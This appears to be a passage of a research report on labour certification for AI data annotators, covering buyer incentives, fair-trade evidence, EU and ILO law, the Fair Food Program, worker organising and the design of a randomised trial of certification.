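Nobody appears to have compared label accuracy before and after a vendor was certified, although lead firms that use test items already have most of the records needed to do so. A developer could improve pay or conditions on one project, leave a similar project unchanged for now, and compare the test scores.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 83%, the developer would need about 2,600 test labels from each project. If one item in ten is a test, each project would need about 26,000 labels in total. The developer would need more if a few people did most of the labelling, because each person tends to make similar mistakes. The developer would also have to keep the instructions and time limits the same, or it might credit higher pay for an improvement that came from clearer instructions.

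## Would AI companies pay for certified labour, or be required to?

Nobody has shown that certified work is more accurate, so AI developers need another reason to buy it. Fair-trade coffee relies on shoppers who see its label and prefer it. Consumers don't see annotated data, because one business sells it to another under a confidential contract and the buyer then combines it with data from many other sources to train a model.

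### Shoppers and the fair-trade label

In a 2006 survey, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for fair-trade coffee, about 16% of the average price. But people tend to give survey answers that make them look good. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, tested what shoppers did with their own money at 26 New England supermarkets in 2008 and 2009.

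The researchers tested labels on the stores' two best-selling fair-trade coffees without changing the prices. Sometimes the coffee carried the Fair Trade label and sometimes a generic one with no ethical claim, to account for the attention any new label might attract. Sales were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label than with the generic one.

The researchers then raised the price of the labelled coffee. Sales of the more expensive of the two coffees stayed fairly steady after an 8% increase. Sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase, as buyers switched to low-priced unlabelled coffee. Revenue from the cheaper coffee therefore fell by about 24% (1.09 × 0.70 = 0.763).

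Many shoppers liked the fair-trade label when it was free, but only some would pay more for it. A purchasing manager at an AI developer is probably more like the buyers of the cheaper coffee, at least when buying routine annotation. One vendor's annotated street photographs are much like another's, and the manager's employer may reward savings. The manager also doesn't get the satisfaction a shopper may feel from buying fair-trade coffee.

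### Who could take the shopper's place?

The closest equivalent to shoppers are businesses that buy annotation directly through the large cloud services. SOMO found that Amazon recommends several data vendors to customers of its cloud marketplace. Amazon checks these vendors' cybersecurity and technology controls, and whether their employees sign non-disclosure agreements, but apparently not how the vendors treat them. Since Amazon already screens vendors, it could add a labour requirement without building a new system, and the requirement would apply to every customer's order.

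A business that pays for a finished chatbot has much less influence. Even a customer who cares about data workers has no certified alternative.

Investors have more access, and one with a large stake can ask to see a vendor's payroll. Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and SOMO counted at least nine other data-work companies that had received money from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. But these investors are often customers too, so they benefit from low prices as well as from a well-run vendor.

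Governments could set conditions when they buy AI systems, as SOMO suggests. A tender that demanded certified data labour would probably attract no bids today. A government could start by asking bidders to name their data vendors and state the lowest hourly pay on each project, counting waiting time as hours worked. A developer that wanted the contract would have to find out this information, and the government could compare later bids against it.

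Pressure from a developer's own staff looks weaker. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on fairness, safety and similar problems inside companies. It found that awareness of these problems had grown, but staff often lacked training and support from their organisations. Some had begun to consult data annotators, though with a good deal of friction. Staff without that support may struggle to win a larger budget for wages at an outside vendor.

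Data workers have done better by organising themselves. In 2023, Americans who worked on Google's AI through Appen complained publicly about their pay and campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union. Their hourly rate rose from $10 to $14.50 without any certification, a 45% increase that is larger than any pay rise in Fairwork's assessments of AI vendors.

### What developers disclose

Lead firms publish policies for their suppliers but disclose very little about the suppliers. In 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta refused to say which annotation services they had used to develop their models. When SOMO asked about working conditions, Amazon pointed to its general supply-chain standards, which require suppliers to keep workplaces safe and treat workers with dignity. Google has guidelines on the ethical sourcing of data work. Microsoft has gone further by assessing the human rights risks in its AI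 supply chain, identifying low wages, unpaid labour and unsafe conditions.

None of these documents, as SOMO describes them, would let an outsider check what an annotator earned on a particular project. Microsoft's assessment is still useful because, having identified low wages as a risk, the company cannot easily claim later that it did not know. SOMO's research covered five companies but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so it does not include all the leading developers.

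Vendors also make promises about pay. Appen told SOMO that it had introduced new rates to ensure every contributor earned at least the equivalent of the local minimum wage. Scale AI said safeguards on its Remotasks platform kept earnings at or above the local minimum. Both statements may be true, but that could depend on whether the company counts waiting time as work, which an outside certifier could check.

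### A few powerful buyers

AI developers can change vendors' behaviour quickly. SOMO linked Amazon to 18 data vendors, and Google and Microsoft to 15 each, while some vendors get between 14% and 48% of their revenue from a single client. Almost 500 companies collect or label data for AI, so a developer that dislikes one vendor's price can approach many others.

In 2024, Google announced that it was ending its contract with Appen, about a year after Appen's raters won a raise. The contract had supplied roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. Appen cut its costs by $13.5 million and dismissed at least 100 direct employees, and nobody has published the number of freelancers who lost work. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing does not prove that the raise caused the decision, but other vendors could easily conclude that raising pay risks losing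 a client.

Data workers can also lose a contract for reasons unrelated to their pay. After Meta invested in Scale AI, Google cut ties with the vendor, reportedly to keep its plans and data away from a competitor. Google's business was reportedly worth $150 million, about a fifth of Scale AI's revenue. A month later, Scale AI said it would cut 200 full-time employees and 500 contractors. A certificate could have guaranteed these people excellent conditions without making their jobs more secure, unless it also required notice or severance pay when a client left.

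The largest developers could afford to pay more. Suppose Google spent $150 million a year with each of its 15 vendors, and they all raised prices by 20%. The extra $450 million would be about 0.13% of the roughly $350 billion in revenue that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had in 2024. The true cost would almost certainly be lower, because few vendors are as large as Scale AI. Cost is a more serious obstacle for smaller developers, but for Google the main question is whether anyone who controls the budget wants to spend the money.

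### Tattle's expensive bid

Tattle, the Indian organisation with the list of slurs, bid for work while offering to pay workers much more than its competitors did. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed its work on 2,000 Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely to hate and sex-related crimes. MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium, paid for the project. Tattle recruited 23 contributors, including journalists, social workers and psychologists, and paid them 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India.

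MLCommons accepted Tattle's proposal, but only as a pilot. Tattle learned that its bid had looked expensive and concluded that it was unlikely to get funding for larger datasets on the same terms. A data worker who had founded her own firm described similar pressure in the commercial market, where new companies quote very low prices to win their first contracts and beat employers whose bids include fair pay.

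Tattle ran six 90-minute workshops, and later shared out unspent money as an extra 932 rupees per person per workshop. If all 23 people had attended every workshop, their pay would have totalled only about $4,200, or $2.10 a prompt. This excludes the cost of Tattle's own staff and the counselling it arranged, but it suggests that good pay is affordable for a small test set that developers will use many times. It would be much harder to persuade them to pay the same rate for a million routine labels.

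These contributors were professionals with direct experience of the subject, so comparing their pay with the usual Indian rate also needs some care. One past contributor, a technology policy consultant, turned the project down because even 1,200 rupees was too little. Tattle's experience is therefore better evidence about buyers' attitude to price than about the cost of paying ordinary annotators a living wage.

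### Automated labelling

A developer can also replace annotators with software. Language models already label text and grade other models' answers, sometimes with people checking some of the results. Higher wages could speed up this replacement, but probably on fewer tasks than one might expect.

In an invented example, a person charges 10 cents a label and a model costs 1 cent. People have to check some of the model's labels, and each check costs as much as a new label:

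| Labels that people must check | Automated cost at current pay | Automated cost after a 30% raise | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.0 cents | 4.9 cents | The model, at either wage |
| 92% | 10.2 cents | 12.96 cents | People before the raise, the model (barely) after it |
| 100% | 11.0 cents | 14.0 cents | People, at either wage |

Without the model, a label costs 10 cents before the raise and 13 cents after it. The raise changes the developer's decision only in the middle row, where the two methods cost nearly the same, and even there people check 92% of the labels. On most tasks, the developer's choice depends more on the model's reliability than on the annotator's wage.

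Automation is a bigger problem for certification as a whole. Routine annotators have the least bargaining power and the most to gain from a wage floor, but their tasks are often the easiest to automate. Certification could eventually cover only a shrinking group of better-paid specialists. It could also mislead customers, since a developer might certify the people who check a model's labels even though the model was trained on years of uncertified work.

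### Sourcing rules in Costa Rica

Some multinationals require better conditions from their suppliers without waiting for customers to ask. In *Responsible Sourcing?*, Alfaro-Ureña, Faber and colleagues (2022) studied the results in Costa Rica. They identified 165 occasions when foreign companies introduced rules on matters such as wages, hours, leave and safety, usually with some form of enforcement. They used tax and employment records from 2008 to 2019 to follow the suppliers and their workers.

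The researchers compared businesses that were already selling to a multinational when it announced its rules with suppliers of other multinationals over the same period. A multinational might introduce rules just when its local suppliers were in trouble for other reasons, so they also looked separately at rules that its headquarters had imposed worldwide. The rules had these effects:

| Outcome at affected suppliers | Change |
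|---|---|
| Sales, after four years | −7% |
| Jobs, after four years | −6% |
| Average monthly earnings | +1.5% |
| Monthly earnings of the lowest-paid quarter | +4.5% |
| Jobs for the lowest-paid quarter, relative to the highest-paid | −14% |

Unlike many voluntary codes, the rules had clear effects. The lowest-paid workers who kept their jobs earned more, but suppliers employed fewer people, and the low-paid seem to have borne most of the job losses. Sales and employment fell mainly among smaller suppliers in lightly regulated service industries, a description that fits many data vendors.

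Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate how the rules affected workers across the country. About 30% of low-wage workers had jobs at affected suppliers, and they gained 8.1%. The other 70% lost 3.1%, because the rules reduced their wages and raised local prices. These figures give an average gain of only about 0.3% (0.3 × 8.1 − 0.7 × 3.1). The losses are modelled rather than measured directly, so they are less certain than the changes at the suppliers.

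Data work differs from this case in two ways, which have opposite effects on how much a country would gain from such rules. First, Kenyan annotators work almost entirely for foreign clients, so higher labour costs would hardly affect local prices. In the model, a country gains most when it exports the work, because foreign buyers pay the higher price. Second, those buyers may not accept the increase. The multinationals in Costa Rica absorbed about 80% of the extra labour cost, but an AI developer with 15 vendors in several countries could probably refuse to pay as much.

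Alfaro-Ureña and colleagues also found no sign that the rules made suppliers more productive or brought the multinationals more customers, which weakens one of the arguments for certification. If the same is true in data work, whoever pays for better conditions will get little in return. Developers have little reason to pay voluntarily unless their competitors have to pay as well, which is the main argument for making the rules compulsory.

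### What the law requires

Three European laws and a new international treaty could affect data workers, but they differ in whom they cover and in what a certificate is worth:

| Law | When it applies | Does it cover data workers abroad? | Does a certificate count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | From 26 July 2029 | Yes, if a very large company uses their work | As supporting evidence only |
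| EU platform work directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | No, only work done in the EU | No |
| EU forced-labour regulation | From 14 December 2027 | Unclear, because it covers products and labelling is a service | As supporting evidence at most |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | In countries that ratify it, once it is in force | Only those working in such a country | No |

The European Union's due diligence directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/1760* (2026), matters most to vendors outside Europe. It requires large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and act on what they find. It covers goods and services, product development, and indirect suppliers, so chatbot annotation seems to qualify even when several subcontractors stand between the worker and the developer. The rights in its annex include a living wage for employees and an adequate living income for the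 self-employed, so freelancers are not automatically left out.

In February 2026 the European Union greatly narrowed the directive. It now applies to European companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. Companies from outside the EU are covered only if their turnover within it exceeds €1.5 billion. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are well above that level, but a younger developer may not be. The amendment also caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and lets each country decide when victims can sue, according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* (2026).

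Companies normally have to reassess their supply chains only every five years, in an industry where many contracts last a few months. New evidence of abuse should trigger an earlier check. The directive also gives data workers and their unions the right to complain directly to the lead firm. If a complaint is well founded, the firm has to respond to the abuse and cannot just refer the worker back to the vendor.

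The directive also covers what happens when a lead firm leaves a vendor, a problem that the Google and Appen case raises. If a vendor won't correct a serious abuse, the lead firm may have to suspend the contract as a last resort. It must first consider whether suspending it would hurt people more than the abuse does, and if it goes ahead, it must give notice and try to limit the damage. But these protections apply only when a company leaves over an abuse, so a company that moves the work to save money can avoid them.

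Certification can help a company meet these duties but cannot replace them. The directive allows outside verification if the verifier is completely independent of the company and has no conflict of interest. A company that relies on outside verification can still be liable. Fairwork charges the firms it certifies, so whether it qualifies as a verifier may depend on guidance that the European Commission has yet to issue. A Fairwork certificate can also cover a single project, while the directive applies to a company's whole chain of suppliers.

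One of the 2026 changes could unintentionally increase demand for certificates. Companies may now ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if they cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. Most data vendors are probably below that size. A published Fairwork report would give a lead firm evidence about wages and contracts without another questionnaire, but the firm could also use the limit as an excuse for knowing very little.

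Fairwork presents regulatory pressure as a reason for lead firms to seek certification. The largest developers still face that pressure, but it is weaker and comes later than under the original directive. A smaller AI company may face no direct duty. Even Google could wait until 2029, although it would be sensible to identify its vendors before then.

The other two European laws do less for data workers abroad. The platform work directive makes it easier for freelancers to claim employee status and gives them a right to human review when a platform suspends their account. It can help a person in Spain who rates answers for an American platform, but not someone in Nairobi doing the same tasks. The forced-labour regulation bans products made with forced labour from the European market, wherever the work took place. It is uncertain whether the ban could apply to an AI model if forced labour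 was used to label its data. In any case, low pay and unpaid waiting are not forced labour unless someone also coerces the worker.

### The platform work treaty and Kenya

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) confirms that the treaty, Convention No. 193, covers online data labelling and content moderation. The treaty protects union membership and safe working conditions for all platform workers. When an automated system withholds their pay or closes their account, they can also request a review with human involvement and a written explanation, which Alejandra, the Appen worker in Peru, did not get.

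The treaty is weaker on pay. It guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. But governments must make sure that workers have the correct legal status, based mainly on how they work and not just on what their contract says. This could turn some freelancers into employees with a right to the minimum wage. Negotiators ran out of time to finish the detailed recommendation meant to accompany the treaty, so governments have less guidance on how to apply it.

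The treaty binds only countries that ratify it. The United States, where 20 of the 30 vendors in SOMO's research have their headquarters, voted against it. But a country that ratifies must protect everyone who does platform work on its territory, according to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*. If Kenya ratified, an American platform could not avoid the rules because its office was in California. Kenya might still find it hard to collect unpaid wages from a company with no staff or property in Kenya. The treaty covers platforms and their intermediaries, so it may not help people at conventional outsourcing centres.

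Governments that want outsourcing jobs can also weaken workers' rights. Former content moderators in Kenya sued Meta and Sama, the vendor that employed them, and in September 2024 an appeal court ruled that Meta could face trial there. A Kenyan bill introduced that year proposed to make outsourcing companies, not their clients, responsible for workers' claims. Under such a rule, a data worker in Nairobi could sue the vendor but not the developer that set the price and the deadlines. A certificate would not restore that right. A binding contract like the Bangladesh Accord could give workers' unions another way to hold the developer responsible, but developers would have to agree to sign it.

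## How can one tell real improvement from reputational cover?

A vendor can easily write a policy against unpaid overtime, but ending the practice is much harder if the client's deadlines and the daily targets stay the same, because supervisors still need the work finished and workers still fear losing their contracts. This gap between policy and practice, called decoupling, can therefore arise without anyone lying. Managers at head office may sincerely believe in a rule that site managers can't follow without missing their deadlines or targets.

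A company can also follow its policy exactly without improving conditions. Suppose a vendor starts sending everyone home at five o'clock but keeps the target at 600 tasks a day. The timesheets are now accurate, but workers skip their breaks to meet the target. An auditor who compared the policy with the timesheets would find nothing wrong.

Practice nearly always takes time to catch up with new policies, so a gap between the two at the first assessment is weak evidence of decoupling. A gap that remains two years later is much stronger evidence, which is why Sama's second score was more informative than its first.

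### The case against voluntary schemes

MSI Integrity, a group that began in a Harvard Law School clinic, spent ten years studying multi-stakeholder initiatives, in which companies and campaign groups jointly set a standard and check whether members follow it. It looked at 40 of them, including Fairtrade, FSC, PEFC, SFI and the owner of the standard used at Ali Enterprises. Its report, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), concludes that these schemes can help companies and campaigners learn from and trust each other but have failed to protect human rights.

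The people a scheme is meant to help sit on the governing bodies of only 13% of the schemes studied and have a majority on none, so companies can usually block a rule that would cost them money. Of eight prominent supply-chain schemes, only one required a living wage by a fixed date, and only two recognised that buyers need to purchase responsibly. A company that refuses to correct an abuse can leave the scheme.

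Critics also worry that certification schemes take the place of better protections. A government may decide that an industry is already under control, or a manager may offer workers a company committee instead of a union. MSI Integrity found that at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights referred to such schemes.

If certification mainly protects reputations, we would expect companies to change their documents far more than their pay. Fairwork's record fits this well, since only three of the 90 changes and commitments at data vendors raised a pay rate. But Sama's longer contracts and the end of screen monitoring were real improvements, so protecting reputations can't be certification's only effect.

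If certification displaces unions, certified workplaces should have fewer of them, but in the Congo Basin, certified timber companies were more likely to have a union or other staff association. In data work, Appen's elected forum in the Philippines might lead to a union, or Appen might one day use it as a reason not to negotiate with one.

The claim about law is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe the laws that governments would have passed without certification. Still, the European Union adopted its due diligence and forced-labour rules after three decades of certification, which counts against the strongest version of the claim.

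MSI Integrity mostly examined rules and procedures, which show what a scheme can do but not what happened to workers. Only five of the 20 oldest schemes had directly measured their effects on the people concerned in the previous five years. This lack of measurement is a serious fault in the schemes, but it also means there is less proof that they failed than the report's conclusion suggests.

### The case for voluntary schemes

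In many places where people do data work, no labour inspector is likely to come, whether or not the vendor has a certificate. Defenders of certification therefore argue that an imperfect assessment may be the only one. More specifically, they claim that assessments expose facts, give managers a plan, and help workers where the state is weak.

Assessments that expose facts should turn up problems the company didn't know about. Humans in the Loop didn't know that some workers could be losing 40% of their pay until it began asking them during an assessment. But outsiders learn such facts only if someone publishes them, and Fairwork now leaves that decision to the parties. Assessments also fail to expose problems when auditors rely on false records, as they often did in Chinese and Indian garment factories.

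A useful plan should produce changes that are still in place when the assessors return. The repairs in Bangladesh pass this test, as do most of Sama's 2023 commitments, though both followed public scandals that put unusual pressure on the companies.

If the third claim is right, certified companies should do better mainly on things the law already requires but nobody enforces. The Congo Basin results fit this prediction, because insurance for all staff was one of the clearest differences there. But in Boudreau's experiment in Bangladesh, badly managed factories did not improve at all. Certification probably helps most where the state is weak but the employer is fairly competent.

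The two sides partly agree. MSI Integrity accepts that voluntary schemes can achieve good results when companies are committed to change, but argues that they can do little once that commitment disappears. It points to schemes designed by workers, with legally enforceable standards, as a better model.

### The Fair Food Program

The best-known of these is the Fair Food Program for American farmworkers. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers, founded by immigrant farmworkers in Florida, began a consumer campaign against large food companies in 2001. By 2010 it had binding contracts with nearly a dozen buyers, but Florida's tomato growers refused to cooperate. According to ProPublica, one growers' association threatened a $100,000 fine for any member who worked with the coalition. Another association created a rival safety scheme with fewer protections and no pay rise.

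Pacific Tomato Growers broke ranks in October 2010, and other large growers followed because they feared losing customers. The Fair Food Standards Council's *2024 State of the Program Report* (2025) explains how the programme works:

1. Buyers, now 14 of them, sign a legally binding agreement with the coalition. They must give preference to farms in good standing and stop buying from any farm that the programme suspends.
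2. Buyers pay a premium, often a little more than a penny a pound. Farms pass 87% of it to workers as a separate line on their payslips and keep 13% for payroll taxes and administration.
3. Farms employ their pickers directly instead of through labour contractors.
4. Current and former farmworkers teach pickers their rights, on the farm and in paid time, usually shortly before an audit.
5. Workers can call a complaint line at any hour and speak to an investigator in their own language.
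6. The council, which is a separate monitoring body, checks payrolls and interviews at least half of the workers present at each location it audits. Some visits are unannounced.
7. A farm that doesn't correct a violation goes on probation and is then suspended. Forced labour or child labour leads to immediate suspension.

The rule on working time is especially relevant to data work, where unpaid waiting is also common. Growers used to bus pickers to the fields hours before work began and leave them waiting without pay. The programme requires farms to count time from when workers have to arrive, using time cards that the workers control. Once growers had to pay for this waiting time, many sent the buses later.

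The programme also ended the practice of making pickers overfill their buckets, which had left them unpaid for roughly one bucket in ten. For many workers this amounted to a raise of up to 10%. The premium seems to have been worth less. Buyers have paid just over $50 million since 2011, and workers' 87% share of that is about $43.5 million. The council has handed out nearly 400,000 rights booklets, and every worker gets one at least once a year, so the premium comes to very roughly $110 per worker per season. ProPublica puts the premium's potential value at more than 20% of pay. Most workers probably get much less than that because, as with fair-trade coffee, participating buyers take only part of the crop.

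### Results and limits of the programme

The council gives each farm a score from 0 to 100 on every part of its code. The averages rise steeply in the first few years:

| Area | On joining | After 3 seasons | After 6 seasons | After 10 seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and hours | 39 | 81 | 93 | 98 |
| Handling of complaints | 49 | 86 | 95 | 94 |
| Harassment and discrimination | 51 | 86 | 89 | 97 |
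| Passing on the premium | 46 | 88 | 82 | 75 |
| Average of all areas | 54 | 83 | 91 | 91 |

The programme scored its own work, and the figures include no comparison with farms outside it. The last column covers only farms that stayed for ten seasons, and the worst may have left before then. But the fall in the premium score is a reason to take the figures fairly seriously, since a council that only wanted to look good would hardly have published it.

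Workers have made more than 4,300 complaints. The council confirmed a violation in about a third of the cases. It settled 54% of all cases within two weeks, but only 44% in the 2023–24 season. It has suspended farms eight times, including six in the first three seasons and none since 2019. A long period without suspensions can mean that farms are complying or that the monitor has become lenient. Compliance seems more likely here, because the council still confirmed violations in 53 complaints in its latest season, most of them less serious.

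Retaliation has been harder to eliminate. The council's tables list more than 100 retaliation violations over 13 seasons. In the early years, nearly one farm in five also obstructed audits, for example by coaching or intimidating workers. The council made managers at these farms apologise to workers in a meeting and promise them that they could speak freely. Data vendors that obstruct assessors have faced no comparable consequences.

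The most independent evidence comes from public birth records, over which neither the growers nor the council had any influence. *Worker-Driven Social Responsibility and Infant Health* (Rubalcaba and Ortega, 2025) used records from 2006 to 2018 and found that the programme's arrival was associated with fewer low-weight births among mothers born in Latin America. Other changes in the same places could have contributed. Rubalcaba said that the mothers' own health had also improved and that working conditions mattered as well as income, according to The Packer's *New Research Links Better Pay and Safer Conditions to Healthier Babies*.

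The programme remains small, protecting just over 20,000 workers on about 50 farms in a country with nearly two million, though many of those hire no pickers. ProPublica reports that growers worry about costs and paperwork and that many are waiting for more buyers to sign. Wendy's and Kroger have not joined, despite a protest march and a shareholder proposal, and nearly all participating buyers limit themselves to a few crops.

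Recent growth has also depended on outside money. The US government gave participating farms more than $15 million, and a private foundation pledged $3.2 million to bring in and monitor over two dozen new farms, or up to about $130,000 a farm. It is unclear whether the buyers would pay for such expensive monitoring themselves.

### Could data workers' groups play the coalition's part?

Data workers have begun to organise, most visibly in Kenya. *Data Workers Organizing* (Mathenge) recounts how moderators there formed the African Content Moderators Union in 2023 after problems at Sama in Nairobi. The Data Labelers Association followed in January 2025, with the annotator Joan Kinyua as its president. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, who used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography before starting a second job writing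 sexual messages for chatbot companions. The association wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

A new initiative, Data Workers United, is trying to connect such groups across borders. More than a hundred people attended its online launch in late November 2026, according to *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026). It brings together data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States with two organisations that already support them, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Berlin non-profit Superrr. Over the next two years it plans to offer training, build a network and support labour disputes, and it may hold a world congress in autumn 2027.

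These groups could take on some of the coalition's work now by teaching workers their rights, collecting complaints and helping decide what a standard should measure. Some workers already have experience of investigating workplaces through the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project covering nine countries in which they study conditions with their colleagues and publish the results. People who know the job would probably notice things that a visiting auditor misses, such as a clock that counts reading the instructions as idle time.

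They lack a contract with an AI developer. Without one, nobody has to let them into a delivery centre, pay workers to attend a session or stop buying from a vendor that punishes complaints. Non-disclosure agreements make this worse, because a worker who is forbidden to describe a task can't safely complain about it. A hotline would be of little use unless the contract with the developer exempted complaints from those rules.

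A campaign like the coalition's might bring about such a contract. The coalition campaigned against well-known food brands for nine years before the growers gave in, and AI developers also have famous brands to protect. There are far fewer large AI developers than food retailers, so a handful of signatures would cover a large share of the work. But a developer can move a project to another vendor within weeks, so an agreement would have to cover all of a developer's vendors.

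An established union federation may be better placed to sign a binding contract than a young association. UNI Global Union was one of the two federations behind the Bangladesh Accord. It also backs an alliance of content moderators' unions that began in 2025 with workers from nine countries, according to the newsletter writer Joanna in *AI for Social Impact Deep Dive*. UNI could contribute its experience with binding contracts, and the Kenyan groups could contribute their knowledge of the work.

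Money and representation are harder problems. A philanthropic organisation funded by the network of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar pays for Data Workers United, but a complaint line has to outlast any one grant. An association in Nairobi can't speak for freelancers in Peru, who may never meet a colleague. Turkopticon, a group for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, shows that people on open platforms can organise too, but it can't stop a buyer's orders.

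### What to check before trusting a certificate

Until workers have that kind of power, outsiders have to judge certificates for themselves. Six questions separate a serious scheme from a weak one fairly well:

- Does the scheme publish its scores and reports, including the bad ones? Only half of the schemes that MSI Integrity reviewed for this put their monitoring reports online.
- Did the auditor compare payroll data with the money that reached workers? The figure to ask for is pay per hour with waiting, training and tests included.
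- Can assessors contact workers without warning the employer or needing its help? Most of the schemes required no unannounced audits.
- What happens to a manager who retaliates? A promise not to retaliate is worth much less than a penalty. MSI Integrity looked at the ten oldest and ten newest schemes and found none whose procedures dealt with the full range of problems workers face in speaking up.
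- Has any company lost its certificate, and does the scheme name it? Of 18 schemes that could discipline members, 11 listed those they had suspended or expelled.
- Who chooses and pays the auditor? A fixed fee from a common fund is better than a fee from the company under inspection.

Fairwork's certification does well on contact with workers but less well on publication and on who pays, and it has no record of suspensions yet. For someone who can't get answers to most of these questions, a certificate proves little more than that the company agreed to an inspection.

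### A fair trial

A scheme could pass all six checks and still leave pay unchanged. Introducing certification at different sites at different times, in random order, would test whether it has an effect. If 24 delivery centres apply, for example, a public draw could pick 12 to start at once, and the other 12 would start later. The two groups should differ at the start only by chance, so selection can't explain a later difference between them.

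Eighteen months would be a sensible minimum for a trial. Fairwork's assessment can take 40 weeks, so a one-year trial might leave only 12 weeks for any changes to take effect. Even eighteen months may be too short to show the full effect, since farms in the Fair Food Program took several seasons to reach high scores.

Researchers who don't work for the certifier would measure four things at every site, before the draw and again at the end:

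- hourly pay, meaning all the money a worker received divided by all the hours the job took up;
- unpaid time, including waiting, training and corrections;
- turnover, the share of workers who left, with their reasons;
- accuracy on the same kind of test items, under the same instructions and time limits.

Evaluators should also track the workers who leave. At a site with five workers on $2 an hour and five on $4, the average is $3. If the vendor dismisses two of the lower-paid workers, the average rises 8% to $3.25, although nobody has had a raise. Sites that fail the assessment or drop out must stay in the results too, or the certified group will look better than it was.

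The number of sites depends on how large an effect the trial needs to detect. Suppose certification raises hourly pay by 10%, and workers' pay has a standard deviation of 25% of the average. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of workers in each group is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (25 / 10)² = 98, or about 100

That would be enough if all the workers were independent of each other. But people at the same site share a manager, a client and a pay scale, so the fiftieth interview there adds much less than the first. With 50 workers per site and a correlation of 0.1 between the pay of workers at the same site, the number has to be multiplied by:

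1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

Each group then needs about 590 workers, or 12 sites. Interviewing more people at each site hardly helps:

| Workers measured per site | Sites per group | Workers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 300 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 |
| 200 | 11 | 2,200 |

Adding three sites to each group would halve the number of interviews, so the cheapest design depends on whether sites or interviews cost more. A few spare sites would also be wise in case some drop out.

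A trial would need around 74 sites in each group to detect a 4% raise, about what Sama's lowest-paid workers in Uganda received in 2025. Using each site's earlier pay records could reduce that number considerably, because pay before the trial predicts much of the pay after it. A trial of 24 sites that found no clear effect could rule out only a large raise, so a vendor shouldn't describe it as proof that certification makes no difference.

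Large AI developers could organise such a trial most easily, since several already buy from 15 or more vendors. Randomising by vendor would be better than randomising by site, because a new overtime policy at a vendor's head office would also reach its waiting sites. The result would apply only to vendors willing to be certified. Adding a third group of 12 sites, where the developer also paid a premium, could show whether inspection alone is enough to raise pay or whether the buyer has to pay more too.
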